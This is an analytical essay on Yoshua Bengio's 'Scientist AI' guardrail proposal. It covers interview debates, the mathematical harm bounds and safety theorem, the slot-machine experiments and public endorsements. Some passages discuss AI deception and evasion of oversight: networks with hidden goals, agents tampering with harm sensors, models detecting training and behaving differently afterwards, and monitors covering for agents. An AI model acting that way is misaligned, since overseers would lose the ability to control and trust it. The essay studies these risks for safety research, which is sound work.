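Bengio told Wiblin that he expected a Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model trained on the same data with the same computing power, because it would reason better. Today's models often write out a chain of thought before they answer, and he said this text can be nonsense that happens to pass the tests used in training. The Explainer's arguments would have to break down into steps that the Predictor can judge, as a mathematical proof does.

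He also expects the system to perform better in unfamiliar conditions, because statistics change from place to place while the mechanisms behind them often stay the same. If stress is the true cause in the sleep example and another town hands out pills at random, 50% of pill takers there would sleep badly. A model that had learned the mechanism would predict this, but one that had learned only the correlation would predict 80%. Bengio pointed to research, some of it his own, in which models that use causal structure generalise better. The advantage depends on the system finding the right mechanism, which the critic of passive learning doubts it can do.

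Wiblin was sceptical that the approach gives more capable models, because he would have expected companies to put more money and people into it if it did. Bengio thinks competition leaves the companies little attention for a different method. Wiblin also wondered how badly current models have the fault that Scientist AI is meant to correct, since they do not generally repeat the claim that the Earth is flat, even though many people have written it. Bengio accepted this for conspiracy theories that a model recognises as such, but said there was clearer evidence of the fault in biases that most of the population shares.

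Earlier in the interview, Wiblin suggested that ordinary models already represent the truth internally, because it is useful, but distort it in their outputs. Bengio agreed completely. This makes it easier to understand why the new training might make models more honest, but it weakens the argument that it would make them more capable. If both kinds of model learn much the same facts, the main benefit of the new training is that users can ask for those facts and get an honest answer.

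Wiblin recalled that models from a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and that developers had to train them much more before they could act usefully. He asked whether a Scientist AI would similarly lack practical skill. Bengio pointed to the same records of other agents' actions and compared learning from them to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its environment works and uses that knowledge to choose actions.

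Recorded experience shows the mistakes that other agents made, but a new system will also make some of its own. An agent that practises on live web pages discovers its own mistakes as it works, while a system that learns only from records may not discover them until somebody uses it. This is an example of the suspicion, raised in the discussion of the summary by Bengio and colleagues, that a less agentic method yields less ability for the same computing power.

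The system may also be weak on questions about people and society, where verified facts are scarce. Wiblin could imagine habits of reasoning from mathematics and the sciences either carrying over well to psychology or "completely falling apart". Bengio said that the system would fail by becoming less confident, which he preferred to the overconfidence of current models. That is the better way for a safety check to fail, but a guardrail that is unsure about most human affairs will either block a great deal or need a more permissive threshold.

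Conventional general-purpose models have become very strong in mathematics, where Bengio's proof-like arguments ought to help most. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software and a library of checked mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). These results make it much harder to argue that the current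 approach cannot produce sound reasoning, though they do not refute Bengio's prediction, which concerns models with equal data and computing power.

A less capable Scientist AI might still find buyers. Wiblin suggested banks and armed forces, which hesitate to use agents that might do something disastrous, and Bengio agreed that early versions would probably go to such users. Its value as a guardrail is less certain, because a more capable agent might get past it. Bengio said that a guardrail needs less computing power than a full agent because it specialises in predicting harm. He could be right if judging whether a plan is harmful takes less ability than devising it. That may be true of a plan to delete a company's files but not of one that involves new biology.

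### Forty percentage points or ten

Even a capable Scientist AI might be the wrong thing to work on. Wiblin thinks many technical safety researchers see their choice this way. In his hypothetical example, current practices carry a 50% risk of disaster, and fixing the most reckless of them would cut the risk to 10%, a reduction of 40 percentage points. A far more rigorous approach that cut the remaining risk to zero would add only 10 points.

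Bengio first responded that, on a logarithmic scale, cutting the risk from 10% to zero is infinitely better than cutting it from 50% to 10%, because it divides the risk by infinity rather than by five. Wiblin replied that he was talking about expected value, and his arithmetic is right on that measure. Bengio then said that the approaches are "not mutually exclusive" and that people should try all of them, since developing his would cost a fraction of what companies already spend.

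The arithmetic takes for granted that the fixes work. Bengio doubts this, because he sees the companies' methods as a game of cat and mouse that a sufficiently intelligent AI will win. Let p be the probability that patching succeeds, and q the probability that Scientist AI works, arrives in time and comes into general use. If the two are independent, and Scientist AI would remove whatever risk is left, its expected value in percentage points is

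q × [10p + 50(1 − p)]

With p and q both equal to 1, the value is Wiblin's 10 points. If patching has only a 50% chance of success, the value rises to 30. If Scientist AI also has only a 10% chance of arriving and working, the value falls to 3. Much of the disagreement is therefore about p and q. The formula also overstates the value of Scientist AI by assuming that it would remove all the risk, when Bengio claims only that it would make unintended loss of control extremely unlikely.

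These figures also can't be used to decide where a researcher should work, because they measure the value of complete success rather than what one more person would contribute. According to Wiblin, most people entering technical AI safety have chosen to improve existing methods, so an extra person might achieve more in a smaller field. Bengio's point that the approaches are compatible is convincing for money, given how much the companies spend, but less convincing for experienced researchers, who are scarce and cannot work full-time on both.

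### Whether it can arrive in time

In a summary of the interview, Wiblin reported the critics' view that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter. Bengio said that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy by April 2026. He does not expect it to cost significantly more than training an ordinary model of the same size, but someone would still have to pay the full price of a leading model for a method that nobody has tried at that scale. A company that used a full-scale Scientist AI to monitor an existing agent would need roughly twice the computing power, since it would have to train both.

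The schedule is also long by the field's standards. Bengio said in April that LawZero would do a lot of engineering over the next year or two. He thought that a small guardrail, or one made by fine-tuning an existing model, could come quickly if he could hire enough people, but that the agentic version might take "more years than months".

Bengio's answer to the problem of timing is to have something useful ready at every stage by working on quick and ambitious versions in parallel. The 2025 paper called this "anytime preparedness". In the interview, Bengio described the early system as scrappy and said the mathematics would probably not apply to it. He still thought it would probably be safe enough to use as a guardrail, and that companies could add it to their existing monitors. If it reduced the danger somewhat, there would be more time to develop the better versions.

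This reply is reasonable, but the version that could arrive soon would lack the mathematical guarantees, because it starts from an ordinary language model and the guarantees require training from scratch. A fine-tuned guardrail would be an improvement to current systems, so it belongs to the first step of Wiblin's arithmetic, where it competes with every other monitor. Wiblin did see one advantage in it. He noted that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor itself, and thought that a less intelligent judge built very differently might be less likely to cover for the agent. A judge fine-tuned from a similar language model would keep only part of that independence.

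Wiblin also doubted that the companies, given their pace, would have the capacity to take in good results even if LawZero produced them. Bengio shared the concern and said the best he could do was provide enough evidence to get their attention. He added that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable to him, and that it would be irrational not to try. That is a reason to fund the work, but it doesn't make the work more likely to finish in time.

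### What experiments could settle

LawZero plans two experiments that bear most directly on the dispute over capability. The first would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and compare each with an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) of the same size and trained on the same data. The second would fine-tune a larger existing model with the Scientist AI objective and measure deception as the fine-tuning continues. Bengio hopes honesty will improve steadily without a loss of capability.

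Most of the open-weight models his team tried score lower on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in scores would therefore not show that the new objective had made a model less capable. Fine-tuning a second copy in the ordinary way for just as long, and testing both copies on new questions, would show whether the objective itself was responsible.

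Experiments could also test the objection about learning. Researchers could train a model on records that predate a set of clinical trials and ask it to predict the results. Its accuracy would show how much causal knowledge it had extracted from earlier work. To measure what acting adds, they could give an agent and a Scientist AI the same computing power and the same unfamiliar program to repair, but let only the agent run the code. They could then repeat the test with a person running the experiments the Scientist AI suggests, which would show how much of the gap those experiments can close and how much time they add.

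Tests on small models may not settle whether the method can keep up at larger scale, because one that keeps up at 10 billion parameters may fall behind at a hundred times that size. Comparisons at several sizes would at least show whether the gap is growing. Experiments cannot establish how long the world has before agents become dangerous, or whether a company will adopt a method that works. But they can affect how soon a large model is built, because Bengio is counting on good results from small models to persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for one.

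## How the mathematical guarantees and first experiments have been judged

Until LawZero has results from small models, the technical case for Scientist AI rests mainly on mathematics. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had become more optimistic mostly because of about eight months of formal work. A 2024 paper puts an upper limit on the probability that a particular action causes harm, and the 2026 safety case puts a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Few outsiders have published a detailed judgement of either result, so the most informative check for now is how much each assumes and what happens when an assumption fails.

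### A limit on the risk of one action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* with an imagined committee of wise people. Every member has a theory that fits the data, and one theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of an action's risk, the majority can outweigh the member who is right. If it adopts the highest estimate, the true risk cannot be higher, but one eccentric member can block everything. Bengio and colleagues look for a rule between these two that excludes theories once the evidence has made them improbable enough.

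In the formal version, each theory gives probabilities for observations and for an event H, which stands for harm. The system gives every theory a starting probability and updates it as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory i in its cautious set if

P(i | data) ≥ α × (combined probability of i and every theory ranked above it)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The guardrail uses the highest harm estimate in this set. The main result is that if

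α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds that highest estimate, for any action at any time.

The proof works because the true theory generated the data. Misleading evidence can lower its probability for a while, but a large fall is unlikely. If the true theory starts at 10%, for example, the chance that it ever drops below 0.5% is at most 5%. If α is below 0.5%, the true theory therefore has at least a 95% chance of always staying in the set. As long as it does, the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

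This result holds even when an agent's earlier choices affect what it observes later. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a single unchanging source. In that case, the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. After enough observations, that theory's harm estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The proof does not show how many observations are enough.

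### Three theories and one action

A small invented example shows how much depends on α. In it, three theories remain after the evidence is in, and they differ on a proposed action.

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm | Probability × harm | Largest α that keeps it in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

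The probability-weighted average over the three theories is about 0.026. A rule that counts every theory gives 0.40. The rule for independent data also gives 0.40, because C has the largest product. With a limit of 5%, the average would allow the action and either of the other rules would block it.

The cautious set gives 0.40 only if α is 0.05 or less. Between 0.05 and about 0.26, the set contains A and B and gives 0.02. Above that, it contains only A and gives 0.001. Both 0.02 and 0.001 are lower than the plain average, so setting α too high makes the "cautious" rule less cautious than averaging.

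If the three theories started out equally probable, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only when α is below about 0.017, and an α that small keeps C in the set. To drop C, designers would have to accept a confidence below 85%.

The restriction becomes severe with the kind of prior Scientist AI uses, which halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit of length. A true theory only 100 bits long would start at about 2^(−100), and 95% confidence would require α below roughly 4 × 10^(−32). Almost any theory that the data did not flatly contradict would stay in the set, including some that predict deaths from harmless actions. The designers also could not calculate the right α, because they do not know the true theory's length. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might reduce this excessive caution.

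### The exploding slot machines

The 2024 paper includes an experiment in which an agent chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns. Each machine has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. The 1,024 possible patterns are equally likely at the start. The agent prefers machines that it expects to pay well, but a payout above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the game. Bengio and colleagues chose this rule to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

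The researchers ran 10,000 games for each of several guardrails, which blocked any choice whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit. One averaged over the possible patterns, two used the cautious rules, and a "cheating" guardrail was given the hidden pattern. With a low limit, no explosions occurred under the averaging guardrail. With higher limits, many did, and the agent generally earned less than under the cheating guardrail. Even the cheating guardrail often failed to prevent an explosion when the limit was 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion during the game.

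The cautious set rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. As α neared 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At values in between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee in this game requires α below about 0.00005, where the agent does almost nothing.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem requires, but the good overall rate came from the less dangerous choices, where an error matters less. For choices with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

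The game tests the formulas fairly, but it is a weak test of Scientist AI because a computer can list all 1,024 patterns and update the probability of each. In the full system, a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities and search for the cautious theory each time somebody proposes an action. Bengio and colleagues leave both problems open, along with how to correct for the network's errors.

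### When the true theory is missing

Both versions of the bound assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list with a starting probability above zero. The 2024 paper uses a coin to show what can go wrong without this assumption. The coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, that heads comes up 60% of the time or that it comes up 40% of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5, so a surplus of ten heads makes the system 98% sure of that theory. A surplus of ten tails makes it equally sure of the other. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance of a surplus at least that large in either direction. More data do not help, because the system keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and in the other.

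If harm occurs when the next toss is tails, the true risk is 50%. A system that is 98% sure of the 60% theory estimates the risk at about 40%. Using the cautious set would correct this underestimate only if α were small enough for the set to include the less probable theory, which puts the risk at 60%.

Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data the system will at least settle on the group of theories closest to the truth. Closeness here means how well a theory predicts the data as a whole. Rare events hardly affect this measure, so a theory could predict ordinary events almost perfectly, count as close to the truth, and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

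A faulty record of harm raises a related difficulty. One theory might describe when harm occurs and another when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, the data fit both theories equally well. If α is small, both stay in the cautious set, so a guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm. After a successful attempt, the evidence begins to favour the wrong theory.

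The 2026 safety case also assumes realizability. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. A correct theory is therefore plausibly among them, though a finite network may never find it. The safety theorem would still hold if realizability failed, because it measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates and not by what happens. In that case, a Predictor could meet the theorem's safety standard and still be dangerous in the real world.

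### The 2026 safety theorem

The 2024 bound assumes that the system has the right probabilities. A network that only approximates them will make errors, and those errors might by chance combine to serve a hidden goal. The 2026 theorem is about how likely training is to produce a network whose errors combine in this way.

The theorem has no general definition of harm. The designers name an event H that either happens or does not, such as the system copying itself to an outside server, or one company acquiring more than a stated share of computing power. For a Predictor Q, the extra risk is

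a(Q) = log-odds of H if the system answers through its guardrail − log-odds of H if it never answers

with negative values counted as zero. Q is "dangerous" if a(Q) is above a limit that the designers set. This limit covers the whole period of use, while the guardrail has a separate threshold for each answer.

Because the limit applies to odds, the risk it allows depends on how likely H is when the system stays silent. Suppose the designers allow the odds to double. If the chance of H starts at 0.1%, a Predictor counts as dangerous once it raises that chance above about 0.2%. If the chance starts at 10%, the Predictor may raise it to about 18%.

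The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. The result is

P(the Predictor is dangerous at training step t) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialised. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the limit would be 100% and the theorem would provide no protection.

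The theorem formally requires only that C is finite and that training never reaches a set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. The proof is a few lines of algebra, as Bengio and colleagues say. The main question is whether C and R are small, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

They expect small values because of the rest of the design. The tagged data and the rule of consequence invariance are meant to remove any training signal that favours dangerous networks. The training score must reach its minimum only at the ideal posterior, and the data and the prior must not have been chosen to steer the system. They also assume that the ideal posterior, placed behind the guardrail, would keep the total risk within the limit.

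Questions about harm must also carry substantial weight in training, because the score averages over many questions. If harm questions make up 1% of the total weight and a dangerous Predictor is wrong on one in 1,000 of them, those errors affect one part in 100,000 of the score. The Predictor could therefore look almost as accurate as a safe one. Training would penalise those errors only slightly, so the argument would depend on dangerous patterns being rare.

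The safety case offers a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and the system becomes as safe as that posterior would be. This result doesn't depend on C, but it requires the network to converge on the posterior for the questions people will ask, which the safety case assumes without proving.

LawZero announced that under clearly stated conditions the chance of a dangerous system is "extremely small", and described the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions. That description is fair as long as readers don't take "extremely small" as a calculated figure. LawZero also concluded that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of the Predictor on its own, but the slot-machine game shows that a guardrail can make a system safer by making it less useful.

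### The comparison with a random network

Bengio explained the guarantee to 80,000 Hours by saying that "not much" evil could come from a randomly initialised neural network, which is where training starts. He argued that such a network cannot do anything difficult, and that training penalises the departures from the posterior that a harmful plan would require. He added that injecting noise into the training steps helps to secure the result.

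In his 2025 talk, Bengio illustrated the idea with the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves in a row to win, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^(−200). Bengio converts such probabilities into a score for agency, which is the number of bits of information needed to pick out a winning strategy, about 664 in this example.

The safety case applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users would require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors with a given loss make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 10^(−20,000). Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and point out that the theorem does not assume independence.

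But that probability is tiny almost entirely because the errors are assumed to be independent. A single misconception, such as that it is harmless to encourage users to depend on a chatbot, could lead a network to make all 10,000 errors without having a hidden goal. If 1% of networks have that misconception, the probability of all 10,000 errors is 1%. Neural networks are useful because what they learn in one case carries over to similar cases, and their mistakes carry over too.

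Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misreading of this kind would count as dangerous in their sense and should be rare. They expect it to conflict with paraphrases, contradictions and other evidence, and so to raise the training loss. This argument is persuasive for misconceptions that the data contradict in many places, but less so for those about a new technology or a new kind of relationship, where the data contain little evidence against them.

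An appendix to the safety case replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric argument. It treats the errors of Predictors in one band as directions in a space with a very large number of dimensions, only a few of which matter for a given harm. If the directions are evenly spread, the errors rarely concentrate in those few dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter, on average 1% of the error falls in those 100, and the formula puts the chance of 10% or more falling there below 10^(−313). With 100 dimensions, of which one matters, the average is still 1%, but the upper bound on that chance rises to about one in 1,400. The argument therefore depends on a network's errors varying in a very large number of independent ways. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can collapse if the harmful directions are also ones that the training score hardly penalises.

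The comparison with a random network can also mislead. An ordinary random network is harmless mainly because it cannot do anything well. The theorem depends on a stronger claim, stated openly in the safety case, that dangerous networks are also rare among random networks that happen to have the same low loss as a trained one. Finding such a network by chance is almost exactly the random search for settings that fit the data, which came up in the 2025 forum discussion. Bengio and colleagues argue that these networks would seldom be dangerous, but intuitions about an untrained network do not support their argument.

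They suggest a way to test their claim that R is small. Researchers could train many networks from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim. But if 3,000 networks all turned out to be safe, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is dangerous.

### Why fine-tuning and misuse fall outside the guarantee

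The theorem compares a trained Predictor with the networks from which training started. If those networks are random, there is at least an argument that dangerous ones are rare, but a pre-trained language model may already have picked up human goals. If one in 100 such starting models were dangerous in the theorem's sense, the theorem could not guarantee a risk below 1%, even if the new training never raised that share.

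The safety case therefore requires training from scratch. Bengio and colleagues still think fine-tuned models can provide evidence of whether the method improves honesty and reasoning. A fine-tuned model might well be safer than the original, but researchers would have to test it to show that.

Misuse falls outside the guarantee because it requires no errors from the Predictor. The argument that harm will be rare applies to harms that need many coordinated errors, whereas a criminal may need only one correct answer that the guardrail lets through. The theorem also does not cover a Predictor whose guardrail someone has removed. By Bengio's own estimate, excluding misuse leaves out a large risk. He told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is now probably more likely than loss of control, because he sees a way to prevent the unintended kind of loss of control.

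### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Predictor's answers also may not reveal what it has learned. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, in 2021. For example, a network that predicts what a camera guarding a diamond will show may have learned that a thief has put a photograph in front of the lens. If its training rewarded the answers a human viewer would give, it may still answer that the diamond is in its case.

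Bengio claims a partial solution. In his talk, he treated the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He argued that with enough data and computing power, its confident answers will be correct, although it may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. He thinks this is enough for safety because a guardrail can refuse any action the system is unsure about.

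Most questions about harm concern an uncertain future, so they can't simply be answered "true" or "false". Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead. The statement "given the data, the probability of this event is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false, even if nobody knows whether the event will happen. A powerful enough Predictor could in principle determine whether that statement is true.

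The safety case precisely defines the failure to be avoided. At one setting, the Predictor fails if it puts a risk below 1% when the ideal posterior puts it above 2%. If the network converges on the posterior, the share of such failures among the questions people usually ask shrinks towards zero as training continues. But a few can remain after any finite amount of training, and an agent that searches for loopholes may find them.

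The Explainer adds some protection because it must state its reasoning in sentences that the Predictor can check. Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not fully solve the problem, since a network might hold information that it cannot express in sentences. They argue that a hidden process would still have to distort many safety answers in a coordinated way to do serious harm, and that the theorem makes this unlikely. The protection against unspoken knowledge therefore depends on the claim that C and R are small.

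When an audience member asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said that the network's statements might drift from their ordinary meaning. If "safe" came to mean "a person would call this safe", for example, the system would be back to imitating people. Bengio had arguments that such drift should not happen but could not completely rule it out, and he proposed tests that compare the Predictor's use of language with that of a normal model.

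### What other readers have concluded

The 2024 paper has had some independent review, since the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted it for 2025. Its acceptance suggests the reviewers found the mathematics sound and interesting, but does not show that they expected it to produce a working guardrail. The code for the slot-machine game is public, so anyone can repeat the experiment.

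There is no known detailed outside response to the 2026 theorem, and no known independent replication of any experiment on Scientist AI. Most of the people who have worked through the theorem in print are its sixteen authors, ten of whom list LawZero as an affiliation. Bengio, Michael Cohen and Damiano Fornasiere co-wrote both papers, with different colleagues on each. The safety case acknowledges comments on drafts from several people, including Matt MacDermott, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Such comments help catch mistakes, but they are not an independent assessment.

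The recorded outside criticism is more general. A commenter on the summary of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues was excited by the direction but did not think the approach gave "any assurances of safety". The comment predates the theorem, which was meant to provide such assurances. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same kind of alignment failures as an agent. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design does not depend on the AI being unable to model itself, since the Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers.

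*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which appeared before either result, explains that people cannot safely use a model for anything if they know only that it learned to predict, because it could behave arbitrarily on unfamiliar inputs. Bengio's group would agree that more is needed, and the safety case tries to provide it through conditions on the data, the training and the starting network. Wiblin reported that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory. The theorem cannot resolve that doubt, because it does not show whether a real training run would meet its conditions.

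### What the experiments have shown so far

The 2026 safety case contains no experiments. LawZero planned tests on small models trained from scratch and on fine-tuned ones, but no results are known from either. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA was donating computing resources. It said they would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale, which implies that much of that work was still to be done.

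In November 2026 LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper, by Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues, but it studied ordinary language models. The team disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching some of it off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could all locate the disturbance easily, often without error. They could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. One Qwen model could do this to some extent without examples, and did better as the disturbance grew stronger.

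Developers have used the switching-off method, called dropout, during training, and sometimes add noise when a model is in use. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues therefore discuss whether a model could recognise from such traces that it is being trained. If so, a model with hidden goals could behave well in training and differently afterwards. The result gives reason to worry about existing models and supports Bengio's view that passing tests is weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence that a Predictor would be free of the problem.

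Researchers could begin testing the theorem's assumptions on small models. The safety case proposes pairs of questions that differ only in form, such as whether the Earth is flat and whether a certain author would write that it is. A Predictor that gives similar answers to both has learned to imitate what people write rather than judge whether it is true. Researchers could repeat the test with paraphrases and translations, and in subjects such as history where the training data contain few verified facts. They could also compare networks with equal loss and check whether anything visible to the training process, such as the size of its corrections, predicts which networks make dangerous errors. If it does, training could be favouring those networks by accident, and C may be too large for the theorem to offer much protection.

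## Public statements of support from scientists and governance advocates

Supporters publicly endorsed Scientist AI before any of these tests had produced results. Some want non-agentic systems to replace agents, at least in certain fields. Others want a guardrail on agents, or something useful to build while governments restrict agents.

### Ardern and LawZero's board

Jacinda Ardern, prime minister of New Zealand from 2017 to 2023, joined LawZero's Global Advisory Council as an unpaid member on 5 March 2026. In LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand, joins* (2026), she said societies do not have to choose between technological progress and safety, and that there was an opportunity for governments and businesses to have the benefits of AI while avoiding its risks.

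Her statement supports LawZero's general aim but does not mention agents, guardrails or the training method. Her experience is in bringing governments and technology companies together. She co-founded the Christchurch Call, an international effort to remove terrorist and violent extremist content from the internet. This experience could help LawZero persuade people to adopt a guardrail, but it does not affect whether the guardrail would work.

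LawZero (2026) had announced its board seven weeks earlier, with Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair. The other members are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce; Valérie Pisano, head of Mila; and Bengio. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of the advisory council. Bengio is the only AI researcher among these seven people.

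The January announcement quotes Bengio and his co-president, Sam Ramadori, on the quality of the new members, but does not quote the members on the design. Recruitment consultants helped LawZero find the members, whose tasks for the year included fundraising and planning how to obtain computing power. People who accept such posts presumably think the project deserves their time and reputation, but promoting it then becomes part of their job. Pisano's membership is the weakest evidence of outside opinion, because LawZero developed inside the institute she runs.

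Bengio recruited the board to help with decisions such as whom to work with, how to share the research, and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*), rather than to vouch for his mathematics. OpenAI is a precedent for this worry. Booth (2025), in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, pointed out that it also began as a nonprofit meant to counterbalance profit-driven companies, and that former staff have since accused it of drifting from its founding ideals. Bengio answered that LawZero had the benefit of hindsight, and that he wanted to avoid profit incentives and involve governments in its governance. Recruiting two former prime ministers is a small step toward involving governments, since neither represents one now.

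### Other AI scientists

On 20 January 2026, five days after LawZero announced Harari's appointment, he joined Bengio on a panel in Davos about new directions for AI. The other panellists were the AI researchers Yejin Choi and Eric Xing. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Choi and Xing both presented their own research programmes.

Choi agrees with Bengio that an AI should learn how the world works for the sake of knowing it, instead of passively absorbing whatever data it receives. But she wants systems to go on learning after release, and hopes to make them safe by teaching them human norms and values from the start. Bengio objected that a system that keeps changing could invalidate its earlier safety tests. He also asked what would happen if it understood human values but had learned to optimise something slightly different. Choi replied that an AI should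 balance many goals, as people do, and consult humans when the right choice is unclear. Her AI would still have goals, so her approach to safety is quite different from his.

Xing was less worried about the problem itself. He called today's AI primitive and thought that systems with real curiosity, where he would expect signs of agency, were very far off. He also argued that the physical world already has checkpoints. Anyone can look up how a nuclear bomb works, but building one takes materials and laboratories.

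Harari compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. By his account, people needed about 200 years of wars and failed experiments, including imperialism and totalitarianism, to learn how to build a decent industrial society. He wanted a "self-correcting mechanism" for AI, so that people could recover from one wrong bet, but said he did not know how to build it. A working guardrail might be part of such a mechanism. However, his main point was that people should be less sure they know the answer, and that applies to LawZero's plan as well as to others.

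Bengio presented Scientist AI as a possible monitor for untrusted agents in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of machine learning's main conferences. The invitation shows that the organisers thought the idea worth hearing, but not necessarily that they thought it was correct.

LawZero's *Team* page lists several people with senior posts elsewhere, including the founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models; the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute; and the chief executive of Transluce, a lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. They are much better placed than a former prime minister to judge the design, and a detailed assessment from any of them would carry weight, but being listed on the page shows only that they have a connection with LawZero.

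Goldman reports that Bengio admitted that few of the researchers and organisations focused on catastrophic AI risk share his confidence. This admission is more informative than most endorsements, because he had good reason to suggest that his view was widely shared.

### The United Nations University's account

*Beyond AGI*, a blog post from the United Nations University, describes the Scientist AI design favourably. It covers the February 2025 version, which had two main parts. A world model generated theories to explain the data, and an inference machine used those theories to answer questions, giving a measure of uncertainty with each answer. The post calls this a "pragmatic path" to the benefits of AI without giving up control.

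UNU presents the system both as a replacement for agents and as a guardrail on them. In its summary, the paper calls on governments to require non-agentic designs in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and finance, and to agree on treaties that bar any country from building agentic superintelligence alone. To illustrate the guardrail, it describes a medical AI that recommends a risky treatment to meet a quota. Scientist AI would compare the recommendation with the clinical evidence, detect the mismatch and block the treatment.

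The post is weaker on what could go wrong. It states that the system cannot pursue long-term goals because it handles each question in isolation. That does not follow for the system as a whole, because a scaffold can carry results from one question to the next, as in the example of the crashed payment service.

The post ends with two reservations. The paper gives no detailed method for building the system, which makes its feasibility hard to evaluate, and it does not fully address problems that require goal-directed behaviour. LawZero's 2026 papers partly address the first reservation, and Bengio's planned agentic version is a response to the second. The first reservation is hard to reconcile with the word "pragmatic", since a reader who cannot tell whether a plan is feasible has little basis for calling it pragmatic.

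### Tegmark and Aguirre on tool AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argue for a broader policy into which Scientist AI could fit. They want companies to build AI that people can control, and to stop short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) until someone knows how to control it. Their argument does not depend on Bengio's design. Tegmark co-founded the institute, which is a donor to Bengio's organization, LawZero, and campaigns for AI regulation with national advertising in the United States.

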